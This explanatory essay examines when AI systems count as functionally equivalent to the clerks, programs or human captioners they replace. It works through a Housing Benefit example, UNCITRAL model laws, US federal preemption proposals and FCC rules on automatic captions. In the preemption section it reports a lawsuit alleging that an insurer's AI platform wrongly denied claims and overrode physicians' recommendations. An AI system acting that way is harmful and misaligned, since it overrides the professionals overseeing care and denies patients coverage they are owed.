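# Functional equivalence between AI systems and the people or software they replace

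## What it means to say that an AI does the same job

Functional equivalence is the finding that one thing does the job of another well enough, by a stated measure, for people to treat the two alike for a stated purpose. Lawyers and regulators used the idea long before anyone applied it to artificial intelligence (AI). US law requires "functionally equivalent" telephone service for people with hearing or speech disabilities, and it lets companies sell many new medical devices because of their "substantial equivalence" to earlier ones. The question of equivalence now comes up whenever an organisation gives an AI system work that a person or an older program used to do.

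Housing Benefit, a British payment that helps people on low incomes with their rent, is a useful example. Local councils decide the claims and pay the money, and central government refunds most of it. Suppose a clerk in one council's benefits office reads each claim, checks the rent and income, asks for any missing payslips, works out the weekly amount and sends the decision. The council then replaces the clerk with a rule-based program, which applies the regulations as fixed steps to the figures on the form, so the same figures always produce the same award. A few years later, it replaces the program with an AI agent.

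An AI system is software that works out answers, such as a decision, a forecast or a letter, from patterns in its training data instead of relying only on rules a programmer wrote. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps by using tools such as a browser, email or code. The council's agent could read a claimant's rambling email, look up wage records, write back about the payslip, wait for a reply and enter the award.

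### The five parts of the claim

Anyone who says that the program or the agent "does the clerk's job" has made five choices, knowingly or not. The right-hand column gives one possible set of choices for the rule-based program.

| Part | What it fixes | One version for the program |
|---|---|---|
| Function | The task, described by its purpose and result | Pay the right amount on the facts in the file |
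| Comparator | Who or what the system has to match | Benefits staff across Great Britain |
| Measure | What the assessor counts | Money overpaid through official mistakes, as a share of spending |
| Tolerated shortfall | How much worse than the comparator the system may be | None |
| Legal consequence | What a pass allows | The program issues awards that no clerk checks |

Suppose an audit finds that the program's mistakes lead to overpayments worth 0.4% of the council's spending. *Fraud and error in the benefit system* (2026), the yearly estimate from the Department for Work and Pensions, gives the national figure for official mistakes and delays as 0.5%, so the program passes.

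The program fails if it is compared instead with the staff of one good office. Rossendale Borough Council, in the north of England, reported errors of about £200 on £4.98 million of Housing Benefit spending so far in 2025/26, or 0.004%. The program's error rate is about a hundred times as high. Some of that gap probably comes from how errors are counted. DWP's specialists re-check a sample of claims and include mistakes by central departments, while Rossendale's figure covers only the errors that the council attributes to itself.

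The program passes again if we keep Rossendale's staff as the comparator but tolerate a shortfall of 0.48 percentage points. Central government uses a 0.48% threshold in *Part 2* of its guidance on overpaid Housing Benefit. A council gets a full refund of the overpayments caused by its own mistakes and delays if they total no more than 0.48% of spending. Between 0.48% and 0.54% the refund drops to 40%, and above 0.54% the council gets nothing. In the guidance's example, a council spends £34,475,000 a year, so the lower threshold is £165,480. One more pound of error would cut its refund to about £66,000, a loss of about £99,000, though claimants would notice no difference in the work.

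The choice of measure matters as much. For Pension Credit, another British benefit, DWP estimated that 28 in 100 claims had an overpayment in the year ending 2025 and 33 in 100 in the year ending 2026. The money overpaid stayed at about 10% of spending because the average overpayment shrank. A program that replaced the clerks' few large mistakes with many small ones would therefore look worse if measured by claims and no different if measured by money. The refund rules also count delays together with mistakes, so a program that never builds up a backlog can score better under them even if it gets more awards wrong.

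The right test also depends on the legal consequence of passing it. If a pass only lets the program draft awards for a clerk to check, an error rate of 0.4% does little harm, since the clerk will catch some of the errors. If a pass lets the program turn people away with nobody reading the file, the council would want a stricter test and a different measure, because a figure for overpayments doesn't count wrong refusals. In *The Last Human Gate*, a paper on replacing the people who review projects inside companies, Canale (2026) treats authority as a separate condition, so a system needs a mandate for the action it takes as well as enough information and valid results.

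### Narrow and wide functions

Of the five parts, the function is the easiest to define without noticing that a choice is being made. Paying the right amount on the facts in the file is a narrow definition of the clerk's function, because the clerk also listened to claimants, noticed when a story was inconsistent and answered for the decision afterwards.

DWP puts Housing Benefit overpayments at 6.2% of spending for the year ending 2026. Fraud makes up 3.6 points of that, claimants' honest mistakes 2.1, and official mistakes and delays only 0.5. A program that never miscalculated would leave about 5.7 of the 6.2 points in place, because it would still be working from wrong facts. The largest cause was savings and other assets that claimants had not declared, at more than £4 in every £10 overpaid. So a program can calculate perfectly and still do little to get the right money to the right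 people. However, the existing offices also failed to catch those overpayments, so an agent that can follow up an odd answer or check a second record would not need to be exceptional to improve on their results.

Hearing the claimant is harder to measure. Under *Section 3* (2016), the government's guidance on backdated claims, a person of working age who claims late can get up to one month's back payment if they show "continuous good cause". *Backdated claims*, by the housing charity Shelter, gives examples, such as a claimant who was too ill to claim or to ask anyone else to, or whose adviser had wrongly told them they were not entitled. A form can have a box for this, but someone has to weigh what the claimant writes in it. Suspending payments raises the same difficulty. A council may suspend benefit when it suspects an overpayment, but under *Part 2* it should not have a blanket policy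 of always or never suspending, and it must consider whether the claimant would face hardship. A program that suspends benefit whenever the wage record does not match is applying a blanket policy.

When the council causes an overpayment and the claimant did nothing to contribute, the council must write it off unless the claimant could reasonably have realised that the payment was too high. If a claimant appeals, the council has to justify its decision, so it needs a record of the reasons. A program that leaves no usable reasons does not do the part of the clerk's job that involves answering for mistakes, even if its calculations are correct.

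Whether the rule-based program or the agent ranks higher can therefore depend on how broadly the function is defined. For the narrow function the program is probably the better choice, and Canale has evidence from a related field. Canale generated 300 fictional company projects and put them through a series of reviews, such as security, legal and purchasing, with the rules and facts supplied in orderly form. An ordinary program that applied the rules passed all 1,700 reviews, while three AI models passed 95%, 83% and 74% of theirs. The choice of measure matters here too, because a project succeeds only if it passes every review, and the models achieved that for only 77%, 42% and 25% of projects. On a task like this, a stronger model could at best match the program.

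But somebody had to collect the facts and put them in order first. Canale treats obtaining a file as separate work from reviewing it, and holds that a test of reviewing cannot show that the work of obtaining has been replaced. In the benefits office, much of the wide function is in obtaining the file, which includes finding out about an illness nobody mentioned on the form or an undeclared savings account. The agent can at least attempt this work, but the program cannot.

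### Where the phrase comes from

Commercial lawyers had run into this problem by the 1980s, when traders were sending each other orders and invoices by computer but many national laws still required a written document, a signature or an original. In 1985 the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) urged governments to review these rules, but little happened. A Norwegian trade committee suggested this was partly because the recommendation included no guidance on how to do so.

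UNCITRAL's answer was the Model Law on Electronic Commerce of 1996, a text for national legislatures to adopt or adapt. According to UNCITRAL's summary, it was the first legislative text to contain the principle of functional equivalence. In its guide to the Model Law, UNCITRAL (1999) explains that the drafters asked what purposes a paper requirement serves, then how electronic techniques could serve them. Paper, for example, can be read by anyone, stays unaltered over time and gives each party a copy of the same data. The drafters did not declare an electronic message to be a document, because they thought it different in nature and did not expect it to do everything that paper does.

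For article 7, on signatures, the drafters listed what a handwritten signature does. It identifies a person, makes it certain that this person took part in the signing, and ties the person to the content. Depending on the document, it may also show an intention to be bound, or prove that someone was in a certain place at a certain time. The drafters kept two of these functions: identifying the author and confirming that the author approved the content. Under article 7, an electronic method meets a legal requirement for a signature if it does both and is "as reliable as was appropriate for the purpose" of the message in all the circumstances. The guide gives fourteen factors for judging reliability, including the size of the transaction, trade custom and the cost of other ways to identify the sender.

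All five parts are present. The function is identification and approval, the comparator is the handwritten signature, and the measure is reliability. The tolerated shortfall depends on what is at stake, so a weak method may be enough for a small order but not for a large one. The legal consequence is only that the message satisfies the signature requirement. Other law determines whether the message is legally valid.

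The drafters chose two functions, identifying the sender and confirming approval, and dropped proof of presence. A code typed on a distant computer can serve both functions, but it cannot show that the sender was in a particular room, so many electronic methods would have failed if proof of presence had stayed on the list. The drafters also left countries free to exclude cases where the form has some other purpose, such as a written warning about the risks of a product.

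UNCITRAL also held that electronic traders should not face stricter security standards than traders who use paper. That makes sense for a law meant to clear obstacles to trade, and the approach has spread. Over one hundred jurisdictions have enacted laws based on UNCITRAL's electronic commerce texts, according to the UN Information Service (2024), and UNCITRAL (2026) describes work to merge those texts into one. It is less obvious that a council should start from the same principle when it replaces a clerk. A committee could list the few functions of a signature and choose between them, but a clerk's functions are harder to list. A council that kept only the two easiest to test would probably lose the clerk's role of listening to claimants without having decided to.

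### Identical output, equal accuracy and equal status

People often confuse functional equivalence with three other things, one of which is identical output. *Gradual Cognitive Externalization* (2026), a paper on whether AI can become part of a person's own thinking, requires a system both to match the person's outputs and to handle new cases about as consistently as the person does. A file of a council clerk's past decisions would reproduce every one of them but could not decide new claims. Identical output is also unnecessary, at least for a council, because two competent clerks will word the same refusal letter differently and still both do the job.

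Two systems with the same average accuracy do not necessarily do the same job. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity in the European AI Act* (2026) describes officials comparing two systems that identify travellers at airports. The systems are equally accurate, and the difference in speed does not matter because passengers are queuing anyway. The officials conclude that the two are the same for the intended use and that the more expensive one is not worth its extra price. That may be reasonable for a decision about price, but equal accuracy would not be enough for a benefits office replacing a clerk with an AI agent. The clerk and the agent might each get 20 claims wrong in every 1,000, with the clerk's errors falling on all sorts of people and nearly all of the agent's falling on claimants whose wages change from week to week. They would then have the same average accuracy but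 different error profiles, meaning which errors each makes, on whom, and how severe they are.

Equal legal status is a separate matter from equal performance. *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026) uses "functional equivalence" for a proposal that courts treat human and AI contributions alike in copyright, patent and tort law (the law of civil wrongs) when nobody can trace which was which. The proposal concerns how to allocate rights and liability, and it does not depend on a test showing that the AI performed some task as well as a person. UNCITRAL also kept function and legal status apart. Its guide to the 1996 Model Law warns against reading the text as making a computer the subject of rights and obligations, and a message that a computer generates by itself counts as coming from the legal entity on whose behalf the computer runs.

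UNCITRAL (2025) takes the same position in its Model Law on Automated Contracting, which covers any computer system that can act without a person having to review or intervene, whether or not its behaviour is predictable. Unless the parties have agreed on another procedure, the system's action is attributed to whoever uses the system for that purpose, even when the outcome was unexpected. However, the other party cannot rely on an action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew or should have known that. Using an automated system does not by itself excuse anyone from the consequences of breaking a rule. These provisions concern contracts, and a Housing Benefit award is an official decision, so they do not settle whether the council's agent may make one.

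## Laws that treat AI like whatever performs a comparable function

UNCITRAL's contract rules determine who is responsible for what an automated system does, but not how heavily a government may regulate the system compared with the person or program it replaced. One way to address this is a parity rule, which applies the same legal requirements to AI as to a non-AI way of doing the same thing. American politicians have proposed several since 2025, and the effects of these rules depend heavily on what AI is compared with.

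In 2023 the estates of two patients filed a proposed class action against the health insurer UnitedHealth Group. They alleged that an AI platform wrongly denied claims and overrode physicians' treatment recommendations, according to *Ten Years of Total Immunity*, a Senate Commerce Committee paper attacking one of these proposals. A state could respond with a general rule requiring a physician to review every claim an insurer denies. Or it could pass an AI-only rule requiring a physician to review only the denials an AI system makes, which would let human claims handlers go on denying claims without that review.

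### The ten-year moratorium

On 22 May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a budget bill with a clause that would have barred states and cities, for ten years, from enforcing any law "regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. Lawyers call it preemption when a federal law overrides state law. According to *House Passes 10-Year Federal Moratorium on State AI Regulation* (2025), a note for businesses by the law firm Goodwin, the clause would have overridden existing AI laws in California, Colorado, New York, Illinois and Utah, plus more than 1,000 pending bills.

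The Senate Commerce Committee paper prints a version of the clause that set four conditions for a state law to survive. The first two required the law to exist mainly to remove legal obstacles to AI, and mainly to streamline procedures such as permits and procurement so that people adopt AI faster. The third barred any substantive requirement on AI, including rules on design, performance, data handling, documentation, civil liability or tax, unless the requirement came from federal law or passed a parity test. The fourth allowed only reasonable, cost-based fees that treated AI like other systems performing comparable functions.

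To pass the parity test, a requirement had to come from a "generally applicable law", and the state had to impose it "in the same manner" on non-AI models and systems that provide "comparable functions".

The word "and" joins the four conditions, so on a literal reading a state law had to meet all of them. An ordinary consumer protection law would then fail the first, because nobody wrote it to help companies deploy AI. Supporters read the conditions as separate exceptions. Frazier and Thierer (2025), in *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*, published by the free-market R Street Institute, treat the parity test as enough by itself. One argument for their reading is that the test would otherwise rarely matter, since a law written to help AI would rarely impose duties on it.

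On either reading, a state could make permits easier to get for AI than for other software, but not harder. Alvarez (2025), in *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, a report for the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that having to distinguish laws that "facilitate" AI from laws that "regulate" it would have made consistent enforcement nearly impossible.

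### What was there to compare with?

The AI-only rule fails the parity test under any reading, because it imposes a duty on AI claim denials that does not apply to denials by other claims software. The wording also creates a problem for the general rule, although that rule appears to pass.

The objection in the Senate Commerce Committee paper is that in most cases "AI will not be replacing comparable technology but a human being". A claims handler is not a model or a system, so cannot serve as the comparator. Software could, but the bill's definitions covered most software that might qualify. An "automated decision system" included any computational process derived from statistical modelling or data analytics that issues a score, classification or recommendation to influence or replace human decisions, so an insurer's old scoring tool would probably count. Even a program that applies fixed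 rules, like the one in the Housing Benefit example, might count as AI, because the definition of AI covered systems that make "predictions, recommendations or decisions".

If nothing comparable is left, a court could strike down the general rule because the state imposes it on no comparable system, or uphold it because the state treats no comparable system better than AI. Upholding it is more sensible, and the presumption against preemption, which Frazier and Thierer mention, might have helped a court do so. Under that presumption, courts do not read a federal law as overriding the states' traditional powers unless Congress clearly meant it to. Lawyers dispute whether the presumption applies when a statute expressly preempts state law, as this one did.

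Frazier and Thierer take the parity test to mean that general laws survive. California's general privacy act, for example, would still bind companies that use AI, but if a state amended such a law to demand impact assessments only from companies using AI models, the amendment could fall. By that logic, the general rule on insurance denials would survive because it binds insurers whatever tool they use, while the AI-only rule would not.

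Most judges would probably have wanted to read the clause that way. They might also have held that a rule about insurance denials does not regulate AI. The committee paper argues instead that "regulating" covers even lawsuits under general law, and that an automated car could do 90 mph in a school zone with immunity. This seems overstated, since a judge would have to decide that a speed limit regulates AI. But the paper did identify a real drafting fault. A speed limit binds drivers and the general rule binds insurers, and neither is a requirement on "models and systems", so the comparison fits badly with the laws that supporters expected it to save.

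Frazier and Thierer, who supported the moratorium, suggest that a state might strengthen its general anti-discrimination law for all automated decision-making systems used in lending, rather than pass a law on AI discrimination in lending. But the moratorium covered automated decision systems by name, so such a rule would still have needed the exception. It could have qualified only if it also bound some comparable system that was not automated in the bill's sense. Frazier and Thierer accept that "comparable functions" could lead to litigation, and Goodwin thought litigation likely.

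No court had to decide, because the Senate removed the moratorium. House leaders had put it in a budget reconciliation bill, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate instead of the usual 60 votes. Under the Senate's Byrd rule, such bills may not include provisions unrelated to the budget, and a ban on state laws does not obviously raise or save federal money. According to Alvarez, Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, introduced a version that dropped the House's exemption for state criminal laws and mentioned federal broadband funding. After the Senate parliamentarian raised concerns, Cruz tied the ban more closely to that money. Alvarez argues that the new text put the whole $42.5 billion broadband programme at stake, not only the $500 million the bill added. Cruz then agreed on a five-year version with Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, who turned against it because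 she thought it would let big technology companies keep exploiting children and creators.

The Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike the moratorium. Alvarez, who opposed the moratorium, warns against reading the vote as near-unanimous support for state AI laws. He attributes the defeat to poor drafting and the awkward changes needed to fit the budget rules.

### Activity that would be lawful without AI

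In March 2026 the Trump administration proposed a different comparator, the activity itself. The White House's *National Policy Framework* (2026), a list of recommendations to Congress, opposes state laws that place an undue burden on people who use AI for "activity that would be lawful if performed without AI". It therefore doesn't matter whether a person or a machine used to do the activity, which answers the objection that AI usually replaces a human.

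If a state requires a physician's review before an insurer denies any claim, an unreviewed denial is illegal whether a person or an AI made the decision. The framework protects a use of AI from undue burdens only if the same act would be lawful without AI, so this rule stands. If the state requires review only when AI denies the claim, a person could still lawfully deny it without review, so the framework's protection applies to the AI's denial. The state could reply that having a physician look briefly at each file is not an undue burden. It could also point out that the framework lets states enforce their general laws, "including particular laws" to protect consumers, though an insurer would answer that a rule for AI alone is not a general law.

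Much then depends on whether a court describes the activity's function narrowly or widely. If the activity is refusing a claim, the AI-only rule is open to challenge. If it is refusing a claim after someone has read the file, AI working alone is doing something else, which has no lawful human equivalent. Activities such as prescribing medicine raise a further difficulty because they are lawful only for people with a licence.

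The White House also wants to stop states from regulating AI development, or from penalising developers when a third party uses their models to break the law. States would keep their zoning laws and their rules for their own use of AI. A state could therefore restrict the AI agent in its benefits office as tightly as it liked, even while it had to regulate a private insurer using the same software less strictly.

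### "Generally applicable" laws

Both proposals exempted generally applicable laws, as do most of the others. Bullock (2025), in *AI Preemption and "Generally Applicable" Laws*, a commentary for the research group LawAI, argues that "generally applicable" has no settled meaning in this setting. All that is certain is that a generally applicable law does not single out AI. California's SB 53, which places transparency duties on frontier AI companies, would probably not qualify as generally applicable.

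Tennessee's ELVIS Act is harder to classify. It forbids using any technology to reproduce an artist's voice without permission, so it does not single out AI, but legislators clearly passed it in 2024 because AI had become good at copying voices. Bullock also discusses laws that predate AI but happen to burden it much more than anything else. LawAI looked for court decisions that would settle such cases and found none that helped much, so Bullock expects years of litigation and conflicting rulings.

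The general rule on insurance denials could fall into either group. Suppose the state passes it a year after the UnitedHealth lawsuit, and every speech in the legislature is about algorithms. The rule covers all denials, but concern about AI motivated it. Or suppose that by then AI systems make 95% of denials, so insurers that use AI bear nearly all the cost of review. Courts might disagree about whether to uphold the same text.

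### Federal bills in 2026

The main House proposal of 2026 mostly abandoned the comparison. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), it would override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model for three years but leave laws on use or deployment in place. *The Great American AI Act* (2026), a summary by the law firm McGuireWoods, adds that generally applicable laws and common-law remedies would also survive. Because the draft sorts state laws by whether they govern a model's development or its use and deployment, a court would not need to ask what else performs a comparable function.

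Both insurance rules would survive, since a physician reviews a denial long after the model is trained. A third rule, which bars insurers from using a model biased against some group of patients, is less certain to survive. *How the Great American AI Act Harms Workers, Children, and Civil Rights* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that development and deployment can't be cleanly separated because developers are the ones who fix a biased model. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, calls the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far but thinks that, as written, its sweeping preemption makes it harmful on balance. One of his worries is that courts might strike down state laws that companies can obey only by changing how they train a model.

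The Out of Control newsletter essay *A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference* replies that the draft covers the development of AI *models*, meaning the trained parameters, and that far more companies build products on top of models than train them. An insurer could often comply with an anti-bias rule by filtering the model's output or adding human review. The essay's reading of the text is more convincing, though a rule that companies could meet only by retraining the model would still be open to challenge.

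Obernolte and Trahan then narrowed the preemption. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Jay Obernolte's office, announced the revised bill on 23 July. According to *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act “the best proposal (so far)”*, from Lori Trahan's office, the bill overrides state law only on the catastrophic risks it regulates and leaves consumer protection to the states, so it would not preempt either insurance rule. Senator Blackburn's separate bill probably would not preempt them either. Mondaq's *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act* describes that bill as overriding state laws on catastrophic risk and, largely, on digital replicas, while sparing "generally applicable law".

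Nobody can run the test on the Senate leadership's draft. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report from September that Cruz, majority leader John Thune and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would override state AI laws, make developers design against catastrophic risks and let the government block unsafe models. The negotiators had published no text. By the end of that month the talks had stalled, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026), and Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait for the lame-duck session between the November election and the new Congress.

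### Neutral law or AI-specific law

In *The Risks of AI-Specific Liability Regimes*, written for the American Enterprise Institute, Lyons (2025) argues that the law should be neutral and punish a harm regardless of the tool involved. A job applicant rejected because of race suffers the same harm whether the cause was a biased supervisor, a faulty spreadsheet or a bad algorithm. Lyons objects to New York City's requirement that employers commission yearly bias audits of AI hiring tools, and to a Colorado law that puts special duties on companies using AI for decisions such as lending and insurance. Lyons argues that such rules discourage employers from using AI in the decisions where it might reduce human bias, and that large companies can absorb the cost more easily than start-ups. Lyons adds that people can test and correct an algorithm in ways they generally cannot with a supervisor.

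Frazier and Thierer also cite the burden of complying with up to fifty different sets of state rules, though this was mostly a worry about the future when they wrote. Bullock (2025), in *AI Federalism*, found that the state AI laws then in effect did not heavily burden developers or users, but accepted that early regulation can lock in bad rules.

Lyons's argument works well against a law that punishes discrimination by software more severely than discrimination by a manager, but less well against laws that hold AI to the standard everyone else already faces. Alvarez cites a Utah statute that extended the definition of child sexual abuse material to cover AI-generated images. A parity rule that struck down every law mentioning AI would strike down this one, and AI-generated images would then face a lighter rule than photographs. Lyons also praises another Utah law, under which AI is no defence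 to a consumer protection claim and businesses must tell consumers when they use generative AI. The first provision is neutral, but the second is not, because businesses don't have to tell consumers when they use a person.

Historical precedent also supports technology-specific law. Bullock points out that American states license electricians and decide how deep power companies must bury their lines. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 stopped states from regulating airlines' "rates, routes, or services", but states kept their own rules on liability for damaged luggage and on pilot licences. If Congress had barred states from regulating electricity except through general laws, Bullock argues, the federal government would have ended up licensing electricians. AI agents, too, may create hazards that no earlier clerk or program did.

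The insurance example shows a drawback of neutrality that its supporters rarely mention. If a state is worried only about AI denials but can pass only general laws, it has to make insurers pay physicians to check every human refusal as well, including refusals of duplicate bills and of claims from people who were never insured. It may decide that this is too expensive and do nothing. Lyons would say that if the old law protected patients badly, the state should fix it for everyone, and sometimes that is right. But the state may never have needed a physician rule for human handlers because a person was already reading each file and could stop at one that looked wrong. If the insurer removes that person, an AI-only rule restores a check that patients used to have without a law requiring it.

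## Disability law: functionally equivalent telephone service and automatic captions

The parity proposals left courts to decide what AI should be compared with. For telephone calls, Congress set the comparison in 1990, in Title IV of the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA), now section 225 of the Communications Act. The law requires the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, to make relay services available to people with hearing or speech disabilities "to the extent possible and in the most efficient manner". These services must let them communicate in a way that is "functionally equivalent" to a voice call by someone who can hear and speak.

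The FCC's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) describes the three kinds of relay service that run over the internet. Video relay connects a deaf caller to a sign-language interpreter, who speaks to the hearing party. Text relay turns the user's typing into speech and the other party's speech into text. Captioned telephone service lets people who can speak but have trouble hearing listen to the other party while reading captions of the same words. Phone companies pay for all three through a central fund, and users pay nothing. Software now captions most calls without a person, and since late 2024 it has handled some text relay too.

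### How a person captions a call

Suppose a woman with hearing loss rings a clinic. The nurse who answers hears her directly, and the nurse's voice goes both to the woman's handset and to a communications assistant in a call centre. The assistant repeats everything the nurse says into speech recognition software, a step providers call "revoicing", and corrects some of the mistakes in the resulting text. The captions appear on the woman's screen a little after the nurse has spoken.

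According to the FCC's *TRS Fund Support for internet Protocol Captioned Telephone Service Compensation* (2024), this was the usual method before 2020, though a provider could use a stenographer instead. Human captioning therefore already relied partly on software. The captioner gave the software a clear voice that it had learned to recognise, and caught some of its errors.

### The 2018 ruling

By 2018 the fund was paying providers $1.95 a minute for captioned calls over the internet that cost them about $1.23 a minute, and use had grown from about 29 million minutes in 2011 to 362 million in 2017. In June 2018 the FCC cut the payment and ruled that captions from speech recognition alone qualify as a relay service.

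The Federal Register's *IP CTS Modernization and Reform* (2018) gives several reasons for allowing fully automatic captions. Without a human assistant, captions can appear sooner, and calls are more private because nobody else is listening. Software keeps working when a storm threatens a call centre. It also costs much less, and section 225 requires efficiency. The section is neutral about the method and directs the FCC to encourage new technology.

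Speed, privacy and continuity are good reasons to accept automatic captions, because a hearing person's call has all three. Software can come closer than any human captioner to the privacy of an ordinary call, at least if the provider keeps the content confidential. The FCC's reasoning on accuracy is weaker. It said that accuracy had improved enough, together with the gains in speed and privacy, to make software "a viable alternative" to human intermediaries, which compares software with the captioner rather than with an ordinary call.

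The FCC also described the function narrowly, holding that removing the assistant did not fundamentally change the role of the service, which was "to produce captions from a user's speech". In the statute, the function is to communicate by telephone, and captions are a means to that. This choice of function resembles the one in the Housing Benefit example, where a program could do the clerk's calculations perfectly and still pay the wrong people.

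The ruling let providers use software alone, software with an assistant, or a stenographer, and customers could choose a provider on quality. Providers that wanted to use software alone had to show that their service would meet the FCC's mandatory minimum standards, and the FCC could certify them conditionally while it monitored their performance. Those standards did not specify how many words a service could get wrong. *Telephone Caption Quality Measures and Metrics* (2024), a report by a working group that the non-profit research organisation MITRE convened, found that nobody was measuring captioned calls against any standard for accuracy or delay. The report dates the first captioned telephone services to 2004, so the programme had gone twenty years without such a standard.

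### Payment and the move to automatic captions

In 2020, the FCC began certifying providers that rely on software alone. Software produced about 15% of captioned minutes in mid-2021, 43.5% in 2022 and 74.6% in 2023, reaching 85% by December 2023.

The 85% figure is weak evidence that users consider automatic captions as good as assisted ones, because providers had a financial reason to favor automatic captions. The FCC paid them a flat $1.30 a minute for either kind. In 2023 an automatic minute cost providers about $0.60 and an assisted minute about $1.04, so they made about 70 cents on one and 26 cents on the other. For 2024 they expected assisted minutes to cost $1.32, which would have meant a small loss on each. The FCC did find that consumers increasingly chose automatic captions when they had a choice, but providers that let customers choose had a much higher share of assisted minutes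 than providers that made the choice themselves.

In July 2024 the FCC split the payment, partly to stop wasting money and partly to give providers a reason to keep their assistants.

| Year from July | Software only, per minute | With an assistant, per minute |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $1.17 | $1.35 |
| 2025 | $1.05 | $1.40 |
| 2026 | $0.95 | $1.45 |

The FCC's *Order* (2026), which set the current rates, adds 23 cents to the rate for an assisted minute if the assistant earns at least $18.38 an hour. If costs have stayed near the providers' 2024 projections, providers now make about 30 cents on an automatic minute and 13 cents on an assisted one before that supplement. The incentive to drop assistants is therefore much weaker than it was, but a provider that pays them less than $18.38 an hour probably still has one.

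Several companies and their experts had asked the FCC to set quality standards before it changed the rates. The FCC replied that it did not need them to see that the rate for automatic captions was far too high. It was right about the rate, but proceeding without standards meant that it was setting separate prices for two services with no agreed way to tell which was better.

### A hearing person's call

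By January 2026 the FCC was saying that automatic captions often approached or surpassed human captions in accuracy. It cited tests at its National Testing Lab, where applicants' captions generally met or exceeded the combined results of existing providers for speed or accuracy.

Even if that is true, and software now captions every call better than the assistant, this would be a good reason to prefer the software but wouldn't show that the woman phoning the clinic has functionally equivalent service. Congress set the standard as a hearing person's call, not the captioner's performance. If an assistant gets 8 words in 100 wrong and software gets 5 wrong, both may still fall well short of what a hearing caller picks up.

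The FCC must provide equivalent service "to the extent possible", and an assistant who does better than software on some calls is evidence of what is possible on those calls. That would be an argument for keeping assistants even if software is better on average. But the FCC must also provide the service "in the most efficient manner", which favors software, since an assisted minute now costs the fund 50 cents more. The statute doesn't specify how to weigh these two requirements, and most of the dispute about human assistants is over that question.

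Elsewhere in the same notice, the FCC does compare deaf callers with hearing callers. It asks whether video relay providers should caption what the interpreter says aloud on the deaf caller's behalf. The argument is that hearing people can hear their own words during a call, while a deaf person signing to an interpreter cannot check how the interpreter has voiced them. Comparing one interpreter with another would give a regulator no reason to consider such captions.

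A hearing person's call is also an imperfect standard, because hearing people mishear things, such as "fifteen" for "fifty" on a bad line. The fair test is whether caption users get the right information as often as hearing callers do. The MITRE group recommended research of this kind, comparing captioned calls with ordinary calls by people who don't need captions. A basic, inexpensive study could play the same clinic call to both groups, let them ask questions, and then ask each person what dose the nurse told them to take.

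### Word error rate

The usual measure is word error rate. A scorer compares the captions with a correct transcript and counts three kinds of error: substitutions (S), where the caption has a different word; deletions (D), where a word is missing; and insertions (I), where there is an extra word. The total is then divided by the number of words spoken (N):

word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

If a caller speaks 1,000 words and the captions have 30 substitutions, 15 deletions and 5 insertions, the word error rate is 50 / 1,000, or 5%.

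Every error counts the same, which is a problem when the nurse gives the woman her dose.

| | Text | Errors | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken | You should take fifteen milligrams of this with food tonight | | |
| First caption | You should take fifteen milligrams of it with food tonight | 1 substitution | 10% |
| Second caption | You should take fifty milligrams of this with food tonight | 1 substitution | 10% |

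The first caption is harmless, while the second more than triples the dose. The MITRE report makes the same point with the sentence "I am not allergic to penicillin". Dropping either "am" or "not" gives the same error rate of one word in six, about 17%.

Detailed scoring rules can make this worse. The group's rules count a telephone number as a single word, so a number with two wrong digits is one error, the same as "hour" in place of "hours". A patient can guess that "hour" should have been "hours", but if the clinic's callback number is wrong, she will call someone else.

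The group looked at a scheme that sorts errors by their effect on the reader. It has four categories:

- **Visible** errors are confusing or ungrammatical enough for the reader to notice.
- **Invisible** errors change the meaning but leave a sentence that reads normally.
- **Minor** errors do no real harm.
- **Essential** errors put wrong information in the right form, such as a wrong time, price or measurement.

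Wrongly captioning a dose as "fifty milligrams" is an essential error. It is more dangerous than a garbled word, which would prompt the reader to ask the nurse to repeat it. The scheme doesn't weight errors, so a regulator can't use it to determine how many minor errors are as bad as one essential error.

Researchers at the Rochester Institute of Technology built another measure that uses a language model to estimate how far each error changes the meaning. In a study, it predicted deaf and hard-of-hearing participants' ratings of caption usefulness better than word error rate did. The working group still recommended word error rate for the time being, because people can understand it and it gives the same result every time. It worried that human judges would be expensive across hundreds of test calls, and that nobody could explain the scores an AI judge gave. Cost is less of a concern now,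 since current language models could sort errors cheaply, but the concern about explaining the scores still applies.

The group also noted that averaging over many calls partly makes up for the equal weights. This works if every system makes dangerous errors in about the same proportion. It works less well for comparing people with machines because, as the group noted, they make different kinds of errors.

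### No agreed threshold

The working group met every two weeks from February 2023 and brought together disability advocates, caption companies and academics. Its members agreed unanimously that no single measure of quality fits every user, and that the quality needed for functional equivalence "may not be achievable today" by any measure, whether the captions come from people or software. The caption companies had an obvious interest in saying otherwise, which makes their agreement more credible.

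The judgement is from June 2024, and speech recognition has kept improving, so it may already be too pessimistic. Deciding whether captions are now equivalent requires a threshold, which the group did not set. It called for more research on how many errors and how much delay users will accept, and wanted the eventual thresholds to apply equally to people and software. In January 2026 the FCC was still developing numerical standards for captions. In a medical trial, researchers would set the largest tolerable shortfall in advance, as a later section explains, but captioning has never had such a figure.

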